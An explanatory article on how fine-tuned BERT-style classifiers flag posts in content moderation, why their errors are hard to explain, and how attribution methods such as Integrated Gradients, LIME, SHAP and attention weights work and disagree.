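# Why the errors of fine-tuned transformer classifiers such as BERT are hard to explain, and what that means for auditing content moderation

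## How a fine-tuned BERT classifier decides whether to flag a post

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and removing, hiding or labelling them. On large platforms, people cannot do most of this by hand. Users of Roblox, an online games platform, send about 6.1 billion chat messages a day, and Roblox (2025) estimated that checking them manually would take hundreds of thousands of moderators working around the clock. Software therefore makes most of the first decisions. Much of this software consists of text classifiers, which assign each text a class such as "toxic" or "acceptable".

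Many of these classifiers derive from BERT, a neural network that Google researchers released in 2018. BERT is an encoder, which means it processes a whole text at once and turns it into vectors (lists of numbers) rather than generating text. To make a fine-tuned classifier, a platform takes an encoder already trained on general text and trains it further on posts that people have labelled. The classifier is fast, needs little computing power and is more accurate than the simpler methods it replaced. But when it flags a harmless post, its engineers can inspect every number inside it and still not know why.

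### From a comment to a score

Suppose a classifier flags this invented comment: "I'm gay and sick of these trolls." The writer is complaining about abuse, and no ordinary rule against hate speech forbids such a complaint.

The software first splits the comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Common words have their own entry, and the software splits rarer ones into pieces, so "trolls" might become "troll" plus "s". The software also puts a special classification token, called CLS, in front of the text. CLS gives the network a place to gather information about the text as a whole and does not represent any word.

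BERT then converts each token into a vector called an embedding, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller of the two published sizes. The embedding is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one that marks which text it belongs to when the input is a pair of texts. At this stage, the embedding for "sick" is the same whether the next words are "of these trolls" or "in hospital".

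Context comes in through attention, the central operation of the transformer, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. From each token's current vector the network computes three shorter ones, called the query, the key and the value, by multiplying it with learned matrices. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$, turns the results into weights $\alpha_{ij}$, and takes the weighted average of the values:

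$$s_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the keys, 64 in BERT-base, and dividing by its square root keeps the products from growing so large that training stalls. The operation on the right is a softmax, which makes all weights positive and makes them sum to one. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices, the same thing fits on one line:

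$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Because the weights sum to one, a larger weight on one token leaves less for the others. If the scaled products between CLS and the words "gay", "sick" and "trolls" are 2, 1 and 1, and we ignore the rest of the comment, the weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Adding a fourth word with a product of 2 lowers the weight on "gay" to 0.37, even though the product for "gay" is still 2.

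BERT-base runs twelve such attention operations (heads) side by side in every layer, each with its own matrices, and mixes their outputs. A feed-forward step follows, which treats each token separately. In the original transformer it has the form

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\;xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

and BERT puts a smoother curve in place of the maximum. The step stretches the 768 numbers to 3,072 and squeezes them back. Neither step overwrites its input. The network adds the output to what was already there, a so-called residual connection, and rescales the sum, so each token's vector piles up contributions from layer to layer. BERT-base has twelve layers. By the end the CLS vector has drawn on every word, and also on the vectors of other tokens that had themselves drawn on every word.

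Only the CLS vector goes on to the last stage, the classification head. The head multiplies it by a small weight matrix and returns one raw score, or logit, per class. Let the logits for the comment be −0.4 for "acceptable" and 0.8 for "violating". Another softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p(\text{violating})=\frac{e^{0.8}}{e^{0.8}+e^{-0.4}}=\frac{2.23}{2.23+0.67}\approx 0.77$$

With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters. That difference, here 1.2, is the log odds of a violation, which *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) takes as the model's output.

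To turn the probability into a decision, someone has to set a threshold, which is not part of the network. The comment counts as a violation if the threshold is 0.5 but stays up if it is 0.8. Thresholds in real use can differ widely between classes. For its classifier of personal information in chat, Roblox recommends 0.60 for messages that ask for such information, 0.55 for messages that give it away, and 0.10 for attempts to move another user off the platform. This model scores each class separately, so one message can belong to several. A message that scored 0.3 in all three classes would be flagged only as an attempt to move another user off the platform. A post may therefore be flagged partly because of the threshold a staff member chose.

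### Where the weights come from

BERT-base has about 110 million weights, the adjustable numbers in its matrices, and two rounds of training set them.

Devlin and colleagues pre-trained BERT on 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces most of them with a blank, and has the network predict the originals from the words on both sides. The network also has to predict whether one passage followed another in the source. Neither task needs hand-labelled data. After each batch, the procedure adjusts all the weights slightly to make the right answers more likely, and in this way the network learns grammar, word meanings and many associations.

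Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and adds the head, which for two classes is a 2 × 768 matrix with 1,536 new weights. The training data are labelled posts, and the penalty for each post is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. Training adjusts all 110 million weights, not just the new ones. Fine-tuning is short. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the data for a standard set of language tasks, and they reported that anyone could repeat each of their results within an hour on one of Google's cloud processors. Fine-tuning still matters a great deal because the CLS vector is not a useful summary of a text before it.

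The model never sees the policy it is supposed to enforce. It has to infer the policy from what the labelled examples have in common, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says of traditional classifiers. If "gay" appears in the training posts mostly inside insults, then treating the word as a sign of abuse lowers the training loss, and nothing in the procedure identifies this as a mistake. A rule like this, which works on the training data but not in general, is called a shortcut.

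Whether a post is flagged also depends partly on chance. Training programs draw random numbers, and a starting value called the seed determines which ones. In the BERT paper's setup, changing the seed changes the head's starting weights and the order of the training examples, but not the pre-trained weights. Devlin and colleagues found the larger BERT unstable on small datasets, so they trained it several times and kept the run that did best on held-out data. Runs that score equally well can still disagree about a particular post.

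### Counting the errors

There are two ways to be wrong. A false positive is an acceptable text that the classifier flags, like the comment about trolls. A false negative is a violating text that it misses. Correct flags are true positives and correct passes are true negatives. Here is an invented day's work on 10,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
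| Violating | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Acceptable | 120 (false positives) | 9,780 (true negatives) | 9,900 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80 out of 200, or 40%. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, here 9,860 out of 10,000, or 98.6%. Accuracy is misleading in this case because a program that never flagged anything would reach 99%. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Roblox trains its filters for higher recall, so they lean towards removing anything that might be a violation.

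Violations are even rarer on real platforms than in the table. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating material. For the second quarter of 2026, it gives 0.07–0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, and 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content. At such rates, a classifier could be more than 99% accurate without flagging anything, so accuracy is almost useless for judging it.

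Publicly reported error rates also depend on the choice of denominator. Meta wrote in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. If people produced a hundred billion posts, that would allow for up to a hundred million mistakes. The later enforcement report puts precision at about 91% on Facebook, which means that roughly one enforcement action in eleven was wrong. Both figures cover all of Meta's enforcement, including human reviewers, so neither measures a single classifier.

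Test results from research need the same care, because research datasets contain far more abuse than a platform does. In *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) fine-tuned a range of models on MetaHate, a collection of 1.2 million social media comments from 36 datasets. Their best model was ELECTRA, a close relative of BERT. On 110,117 test comments, it produced 19,882 true positives, 8,215 false positives, 3,393 false negatives and 78,627 true negatives, for a precision of 71% and a recall of 85%. The paper's headline F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) is 0.898, but this is an average over both classes, dominated by the non-hateful comments, which are more numerous and easier to classify. The F1 score for hate speech alone, calculated from the same counts, is 0.77.

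About 21% of those test comments were hateful. Suppose the model were used on a stream where only 0.2% of posts are hateful, and its error rates stayed the same, which may be optimistic. Out of 100,000 posts, it would catch 171 of the 200 violations and wrongly flag about 9,400 acceptable posts, so its precision would be below 2%. A platform would raise the threshold to avoid this, at the expense of recall, but the rarity of hateful posts explains why false positives are such a large part of the moderation problem even with a good model.

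All these counts also treat the human labels as correct, so some of the "errors" are mistakes in the labels. Chapagain and colleagues suspected that a small but significant share of the MetaHate labels were wrong, especially on political or subjective comments. Labellers can also disagree with each other, and Roblox treats a policy as clear enough to enforce when its labellers agree at least 80% of the time.

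### Why nobody can read the reason off the weights

Older filters did not have this problem. A word list flags a post because the post contains a listed word, and the word is the reason. A linear model is only a little more complicated. It gives every word a weight $w$ and adds the weights to an offset $b$:

$$F(\text{text})=b+\sum_i w(t_i)$$

Suppose the offset is −1.0, "gay" has a weight of 1.3, "sick" 0.4, "trolls" 0.5, and the other words 0. The comment then gets log odds of 1.2 and a probability of 0.77, the same as from the BERT classifier above, but here anyone can see how much each word contributed. Without "gay" the total is −0.1, the probability is 0.48, and the comment passes at a threshold of 0.5. An engineer who finds the weight of 1.3 indefensible can change it, knowing that this will affect only the scores of posts containing "gay".

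The BERT classifier's score of 1.2 can't be divided into a weight for each word. "Gay" has an embedding of 768 numbers, which the network uses for the word in all its senses, and none of them is a weight for or against abuse. The embeddings for the whole vocabulary take up about 23 million weights. Nearly all the rest, some 85 million, are in the matrices of the twelve layers, which process every token of every post. No single weight represents a rule, and changing one can alter decisions on texts unrelated to the comment in question. In a small demonstration with film reviews, Leemann and colleagues scored two pieces of text separately and then joined together. The joint score was the sum of the separate scores for a linear model, but not for BERT.

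Platforms accept this because the encoders perform better, though by less than one might expect. On MetaHate, a linear model reached an F1 score of 0.838, BERT 0.881 and ELECTRA 0.898, all averaged over both classes. The encoders gain the extra points by using context, which also prevents a post's score from being divided into separate contributions from each word.

### Encoders beside larger models in 2026

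Encoder classifiers are no longer the only models used for content moderation. Large language models, which are far bigger and can write text, can judge a post against a written policy, often with stated reasons. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move towards "more advanced AI systems", each taking over only after it has consistently beaten the existing methods in tests. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked for public comments in October on how such systems compare with existing classifiers and human review, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit that many researchers have relied on, will shut down at the end of December. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes this to advances in AI and falling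 demand for a standalone tool.

Encoders are still used, though, where volume is high and the task is narrow. The Roblox classifier with the uneven thresholds is a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a multilingual descendant of BERT. It processes up to 512 tokens of conversation at a time. On Roblox's own benchmark it has an F1 score of about 89%, compared with 66% for the best of the larger general-purpose safety models tested. Those models don't specialize in personal information, so the comparison somewhat favors Roblox's classifier. Speed matters at least as much as accuracy. Roblox's text filters together handle more than 750,000 requests a second, and to reach that rate the company compresses its large models into smaller ones. Wikipedia's editing software also has a BERT-based feature, Tone Check, which looks for biased language in edits. A planning page on Wikimedia Phabricator lists its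 rollout to further wikis.

The two kinds of model also work in sequence. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers, tuned for high recall, to find content in sensitive areas such as self-harm, and passes only that content to a larger, slower model that reasons from the policy. It cites cost and delay as reasons for not sending everything to the larger model, and says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than that model. In such a setup, a post that the small classifier misses never reaches the larger model, which could have given a reason for its decision.

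## What counts as an explanation of a wrong prediction

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) tried to explain the mistakes of a classifier much like the one described above. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT that was pre-trained for longer, on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments, a public archive of reader comments from about 50 news sites. They tested it on 4,000 others. The model correctly flagged 196 toxic comments and passed 3,566 acceptable ones. It wrongly flagged 118 acceptable comments and missed 120 toxic ones.

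The model classified 3,762 of the 4,000 comments correctly, an accuracy of 94%. But only 316 of the comments were toxic, so labeling every comment non-toxic would have been 92% accurate. Of the 314 comments the model flagged, 118 were acceptable, so 38% of its flags were wrong. It also missed 38% of the toxic comments.

To find out why, Dhara and Sheth used two post-hoc explanation methods, which compute explanations after the fact for models that were not designed to be interpretable. Both give every token an importance score. SHAP computes the score by hiding tokens in many combinations, and Integrated Gradients by adding up the model's sensitivity to each token as the input changes from empty to the real comment. SHAP put most of the weight on a few words. In correctly flagged comments these were the insults, and in some false positives they were a single swear word or political term.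 Integrated Gradients spread the weight more widely, which made its output harder to read. For one comment that the model correctly passed, the top three tokens were "away", "war" and "to".

These observations come from selected examples. Dhara and Sheth picked comments on which the model was confident, and they did not measure whether the highlighted words drove the scores. They also used different comments to illustrate the two methods, so some of the difference between the methods may come from the comments themselves.

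### Wrong by what standard?

One of the false positives mocks Hillary Clinton: "'Lady' Hillary sure enjoys looking down on us poor, deplorable masses". During her 2016 presidential campaign, Clinton said that half of her opponent's supporters belonged in a "basket of deplorables". The comment is sarcastic and contemptuous, but it contains no swear word or threat. Dhara and Sheth present it as a case of a model giving too much weight to individual words. One could equally argue that the comment is rude, so the model was right and the label is too lenient.

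The label comes from a small group of people. Civil Comments raters read each comment on its own and chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make the rater somewhat likely to leave the discussion. Dhara and Sheth counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had chosen one of the two toxic answers. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that 66% of 1.25 million of these comments had exactly four raters. With four raters, two toxic votes make a comment toxic and one does not, so a single vote can decide whether the model's prediction counts as an error.

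Yue and Vance also drew one rater per comment at random and compared that rater with the majority of the others. The single rater caught 59.5% of the comments that the others called toxic and flagged 6.5% of the rest. Dhara and Sheth's model caught 62% and flagged 3.2%. The model seems to match the labels at least as well as a single rater would, though the comparison is rough because the samples differ and a majority of three is a less reliable reference than a majority of four.

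The labels also depend on what the raters see and who they are. For about 9,900 replies in the archive, a second group of raters could read the comment being answered. They called 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) gave the same set of Civil Comments posts to three groups of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. The groups' ratings differed significantly on comments about these identities.

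Errors are more common on posts that people label differently. In the HateXplain dataset, three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, fine-tuned BERT on the majority labels. The model was about 80% accurate on posts where all three workers agreed, and 58% accurate where they did not. When the workers were split between "hate speech" and "offensive" and the model chose wrongly, its average confidence was still 71%.

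The workers had also marked the words that led them to their choice of label. On these split posts, Muhumuza and colleagues compared pairs of workers who had chosen different labels. In 58% of the pairs, both workers had marked more than half of the words that either had marked. Some pairs had marked exactly the same words. People can agree on the evidence but set different thresholds for a label, and highlighting words can't show those thresholds.

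Some differences between annotators' answers are not real conflicts. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on how readers reason about toxic comments in context, annotators reviewed their disagreements. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and counted different answers as agreement if they accepted them as equally right, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective.

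A platform enforces a written policy rather than asking whether a comment would make someone leave. *CoPE* (2025) describes such policies as black-and-white codes that frontline reviewers must apply largely without discretion. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call labels that follow such a policy prescriptive, and labels that record the annotators' own views descriptive. They had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People asked for their personal feeling reached 0.20, and people given detailed guidelines reached 0.78. A short definition of hate speech did not help on its own, as the group given only that reached 0.15.

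Raters for Civil Comments reported their own reactions, so its labels are descriptive. A model's prediction can be wrong by such a label but right under a policy, or the reverse. Whether it is right also depends on which policy is used. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) examines 20 definitions from research, platforms, official documents and chatbots, and identifies 14 elements that a definition may include or omit, such as exceptions or a mention of implicit hate. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) notes that common benchmarks, including Civil Comments, combine several criteria into one label, even though a joke full of obscenities may break a rule about wording but not one about hostile intent.

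Even a written policy leaves some cases open. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had two AI models apply the policy of the social network Bluesky and cite the rules they relied on. When one model labeled a post rude and the other labeled it safe, human annotators agreed in 60% of cases on which model had cited the better policy support, but in only 40% on which had made the better decision.

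The flag on the "Lady" Hillary comment is an error according to the comment's label. It is also an error under a hate speech policy that protects groups defined by traits such as race or religion, since the writer attacks a politician for her attitude. The flag could be correct under a news site's rule that commenters stay civil about public figures. Four raters are too few to establish whether most readers would call the comment toxic, and the answer probably depends on the readers' politics. An auditor can at least check how contested a label is before trying to explain an error, because the Civil Comments files record the share of raters who voted toxic.

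### Four questions in one

Suppose that everyone agrees the flag was wrong, as they might for the invented comment in the previous section, "I'm gay and sick of these trolls." The question "why was it wrong?" can still mean four different things:

- Which words drove the score? Perhaps "gay" raised it.
- What did the model compute inside? An answer would name parts of the network, such as the attention heads that carried information from "gay" to the CLS vector.
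- Which training examples taught it that? They might be abusive posts that contained the word.
- Why did it not reach the right answer instead? Perhaps the model never learned that "sick of these trolls" is how people complain about abuse.

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) describe how separate research communities have worked on words, components and training data, and argue that the three fields share most of their techniques. But the explanations they produce are not interchangeable. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) notes that word highlights may show which inputs mattered but not why. If "gay" raised the score, the training posts could be wrongly labelled, or correctly labelled but one-sided as a collection, and an engineer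 would fix these two problems differently. A list of influential training posts, in turn, does not show which of their many words the model learned from.

The easiest question to overlook is why the model didn't predict the right answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) takes from the social sciences the idea that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?". If Elmo drinks water, "he was thirsty" explains why he drank, but not why he chose water over tea.

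With two classes, ordinary importance scores may seem to capture the contrast between them already, since the log odds compare the two. There is also evidence that the contrast matters less than the theory suggests. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) computed explanations for RoBERTa and two other models with and without a named alternative, and asked people to mark words under both conditions. The explanations with and without the alternative largely agreed, for both the models and the people.

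But both versions score words by their effect on the output, and the problem with the trolls comment is that some words lacked the effect they should have had. "Sick of these trolls" should have lowered the classifier's score. An importance score near zero would show that it didn't, but not why. Finding an edit that changes the decision, which *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) treats as a separate, counterfactual kind of explanation, doesn't help much either. Deleting "gay" might get the comment through, which would show the writer how to get past the filter but not why it fails on complaints.

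### Faithful and plausible

An explanation of a wrong prediction can be convincing but false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. A program trained on human-written explanations to justify each decision may sound very plausible, but nothing ensures that its text has any connection with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning.

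Two rules for testing follow from the distinction. People should not judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Tests should also not compare explanations with human answers, because human answers reflect what the model should have done. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation method should work on incorrect predictions just as it does on correct ones.

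An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and so make better decisions with the system than without it. Yet the highlights would not show how the model made its predictions, because they were chosen at random.

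Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the definition is incomplete, because nobody has defined a model's "reasoning process". They found that researchers rely on three assumptions instead. The first is that two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. The second is that a model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs is reasoning similarly. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each contributes independently of the rest. This last assumption fits BERT badly, because its scores don't divide into separate contributions from each word. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the computation and must leave something out. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for a given task or kind of input. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of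 Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can still test faithfulness only indirectly, and that conclusions vary across tasks and models.

### Why errors should be the hardest case

These definitions lead to an argument that wrong predictions are harder to explain than right ones:

1. Nobody can compare an explanation with the model's real reason, because nobody can read that reason off the weights.
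2. In practice, people compare it with the reason they would have given themselves.
3. When the prediction is right, this comparison is worth something. There is a good reason for the verdict, and a model that is usually right probably responds to something connected with it.
4. When the prediction is wrong, there is no good reason for the verdict, so people have nothing to compare the explanation with.

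If this is correct, an explanation's plausibility is weak evidence that it is faithful when the prediction is right, and almost no evidence when the prediction is wrong. A strange set of highlighted words could accurately reflect a strange computation or be an artefact of the explanation method, and nobody can tell which just by looking at the words.

The argument makes correct predictions seem easier to explain than they are. A model can flag an abusive post because of a shortcut, in which case an explanation that highlights the insults will look plausible but be false. SHAP also runs the same calculation whether the prediction is right or wrong. The only difference is how far a person's guess about the model's reasons can be trusted, which is a matter of degree.

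Errors with an obvious trigger word are a problem for the other half of the argument. Most people who see that a filter has blocked the trolls comment will guess that "gay" was the cause. They can't justify the verdict, but they know something about how filters go wrong. They can easily check the guess by removing the word and scoring the comment again. In this respect, the error may be easier to explain than a correct flag on a post with five insults, where removing any one of them would not change the verdict.

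However, the obvious guess about what caused an error can be wrong. Yue and Vance give the example "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child." None of the comment's raters called it toxic, but Claude Haiku 5.5, a large language model, did. A reader would probably blame the lead paint, but Haiku changed its answer when Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they". Across the archive, Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments with no form of "you" and 51% of those with four or more. The pattern was weaker in Detoxify, a BERT model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, whose rate rose from 2.6% to 8.4%. The rate for individual human raters rose from 5.9% to 10.0%. Few people would suspect the word "you", so if an importance method highlighted it, a reader might well conclude that the method was broken.

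Toxic comments that the classifier misses usually contain no trigger word that one could delete to test a guess about the error. These comments make up 120 of the 238 errors in the test by Dhara and Sheth, who describe them as indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context, with weak and scattered importance scores. A reader can often say what makes such a comment toxic, but that does not explain why the classifier gave it a low toxicity score.

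## Word-importance scores, and why transformers do not fit them

The most direct answer to "which words drove the score?" is a list with a number beside each word. A linear filter's word weights already form such a list. Importance methods try to produce one for models such as BERT. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the form that most of these methods share as

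$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $\phi_i$ is the word's importance score, and $\phi_0$ is the score of a reference text in which every word is absent. The methods differ in how they calculate $\phi_i$. They also differ in what they treat as an absent word, because a fine-tuned classifier has no built-in way to mark a word as absent.

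### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

A gradient is a slope. It gives the rate at which the score $F$ changes when one input number changes slightly. In BERT-base the embedding $e_i$ of token $i$ has 768 numbers, so each token has 768 slopes. One common way to turn them into a single score is to multiply each slope by the number it belongs to and add up the products:

$$\phi_i=\sum_k e_{ik}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{ik}}$$

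For a linear model, this recovers each word's exact contribution. It is also fast, taking Leemann and colleagues about 0.01 seconds per text, against nearly 12 seconds for SHAP. The calculation never removes a word, since a slope only describes tiny changes to the text as it stands.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how the gradient method can fail. Its example is the function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the method gives $x$ no importance, although raising $x$ from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. Probabilities flatten out in a similar way. The slope of a probability with respect to the log odds is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.01 at 0.99. Every insult in a post full of insults can therefore have a tiny gradient.

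Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral input $x'$, the baseline, to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, the program takes 20 to 300 points along the line, computes the gradient at each and averages them. For text, a vector of zeros usually represents an absent word. Summing the result over a token's 768 numbers gives the token's score. The scores of all tokens add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, the whole difference between the model's output for the real text and its output for the baseline. This property is called completeness.

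The choice of baseline can greatly change the importance scores. Sarpong and Commey use the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets a score of ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both sets of scores are correct, because the second set explains only the effect of changing $x_2$.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies a few reasonable axioms, such as giving equal scores to inputs with identical roles. Other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave sets of axioms that do single it out, but none of these results determine which baseline to use.

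### LIME and SHAP

LIME treats the classifier as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for a single text:

1. Delete random words from the text, many times over, to make a large set of variants. The number of deleted words also varies at random.
2. Run the classifier on every variant $z$ to get its score $f(z)$.
3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, $\pi(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$.
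4. Fit a linear model $g$ with at most $K$ words by minimising $\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2$.

The weights of the fitted model are the importance scores. LIME makes a word absent by deleting it, though some versions replace it with a mask token. The user has to choose $K$, the width $\sigma$ and the number of variants. The variants are random, so two runs on the same post can give different scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting LIME.

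SHAP, which comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows an idea from game theory. Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. For SHAP the players are words and the payoff is the classifier's score. Suppose the words of a post arrive one at a time in random order. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score at the moment it arrives:

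$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

In this formula, $N$ is the set of all $d$ words, $S$ is a group of words already present, and $v(S)$ is the score with only those words present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in $S$ arrive before word $i$.

The comment "I'm gay and sick of these trolls" has seven words and so 128 possible groups. Each further word doubles that number, and beyond about 20 words the exact calculation is generally infeasible. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, samples some of the groups and fits a linear model to them, much as LIME does, but with weights that lead to Shapley values:

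$$\pi(z)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

Here $|z|$ is the number of words present. For a seven-word comment, a variant with one word left gets a weight of 0.143, the same as a variant with one word missing. A variant with three words left gets 0.014. SHAP thus relies heavily on how the classifier scores words in isolation.

Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley values are the only scores of the additive form with a certain set of desirable properties, including that the scores add up to the prediction. But the proof takes $v$ as given, and someone still has to decide what replaces an absent word. Sarpong and Commey list three options: a fixed substitute such as a padding token, words drawn from other texts, or words that are likely given the remaining ones. These options can give different scores for the same post.

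Even with the same baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, which limits the result, while the Shapley method splits it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

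### Can attention weights serve as importance scores?

Attention weights seem to avoid these choices, because the model has already computed them and they determine how much each token contributes to the next layer. Researchers often displayed them as explanations before transformers became common.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice. Their main models were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text in sequence, with a single attention layer on top. They first compared the ranking of words by attention with a ranking by gradients and a ranking by how much the prediction changed when they left each word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the attention ranking had an average tau of 0.37 with the gradient ranking and about 0.30 with the leave-one-out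 ranking. On posts about hockey and baseball, the values were between 0.05 and 0.14.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models and nothing else. Shuffling the weights among the words often barely changed the prediction. A targeted search also found very different weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the altered weights on "was", but the model gave the same score. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible, so a heat map of attention is misleading. The exception was a medical task in which a few words strongly indicated diabetes. When those words were present, changing the weights did change the prediction.

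In reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of rankings but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had altered them separately for each text, and no trained model had produced the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests of their own:

- They forced all attention weights to be equal. The F1 score fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes. They concluded that the news data could not settle the dispute, because the model hardly needed attention there.
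- They trained eight models with different random seeds to see how much attention varies anyway. It was stable for short film reviews but fairly arbitrary for patients without diabetes.
- They gave the attention weights to a simpler network that looked at each word without its context. On longer film reviews, this network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
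- They trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. This was harder than altering weights text by text, but it worked. When they gave the new weights for the longer film reviews to the simpler network, its F1 score was only 0.700.

The third test is good evidence that attention picks out words that matter for the task. The fourth is more important for an auditor who wants to know why a particular model flagged a particular post, because it shows that a model can make nearly the same predictions with its attention on different words. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that this should concern anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in attention weights. They argue that attention can still be *an* explanation, even if it is not the only one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides relied mainly on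 experiments, and derives mathematically how attention relates to other methods.

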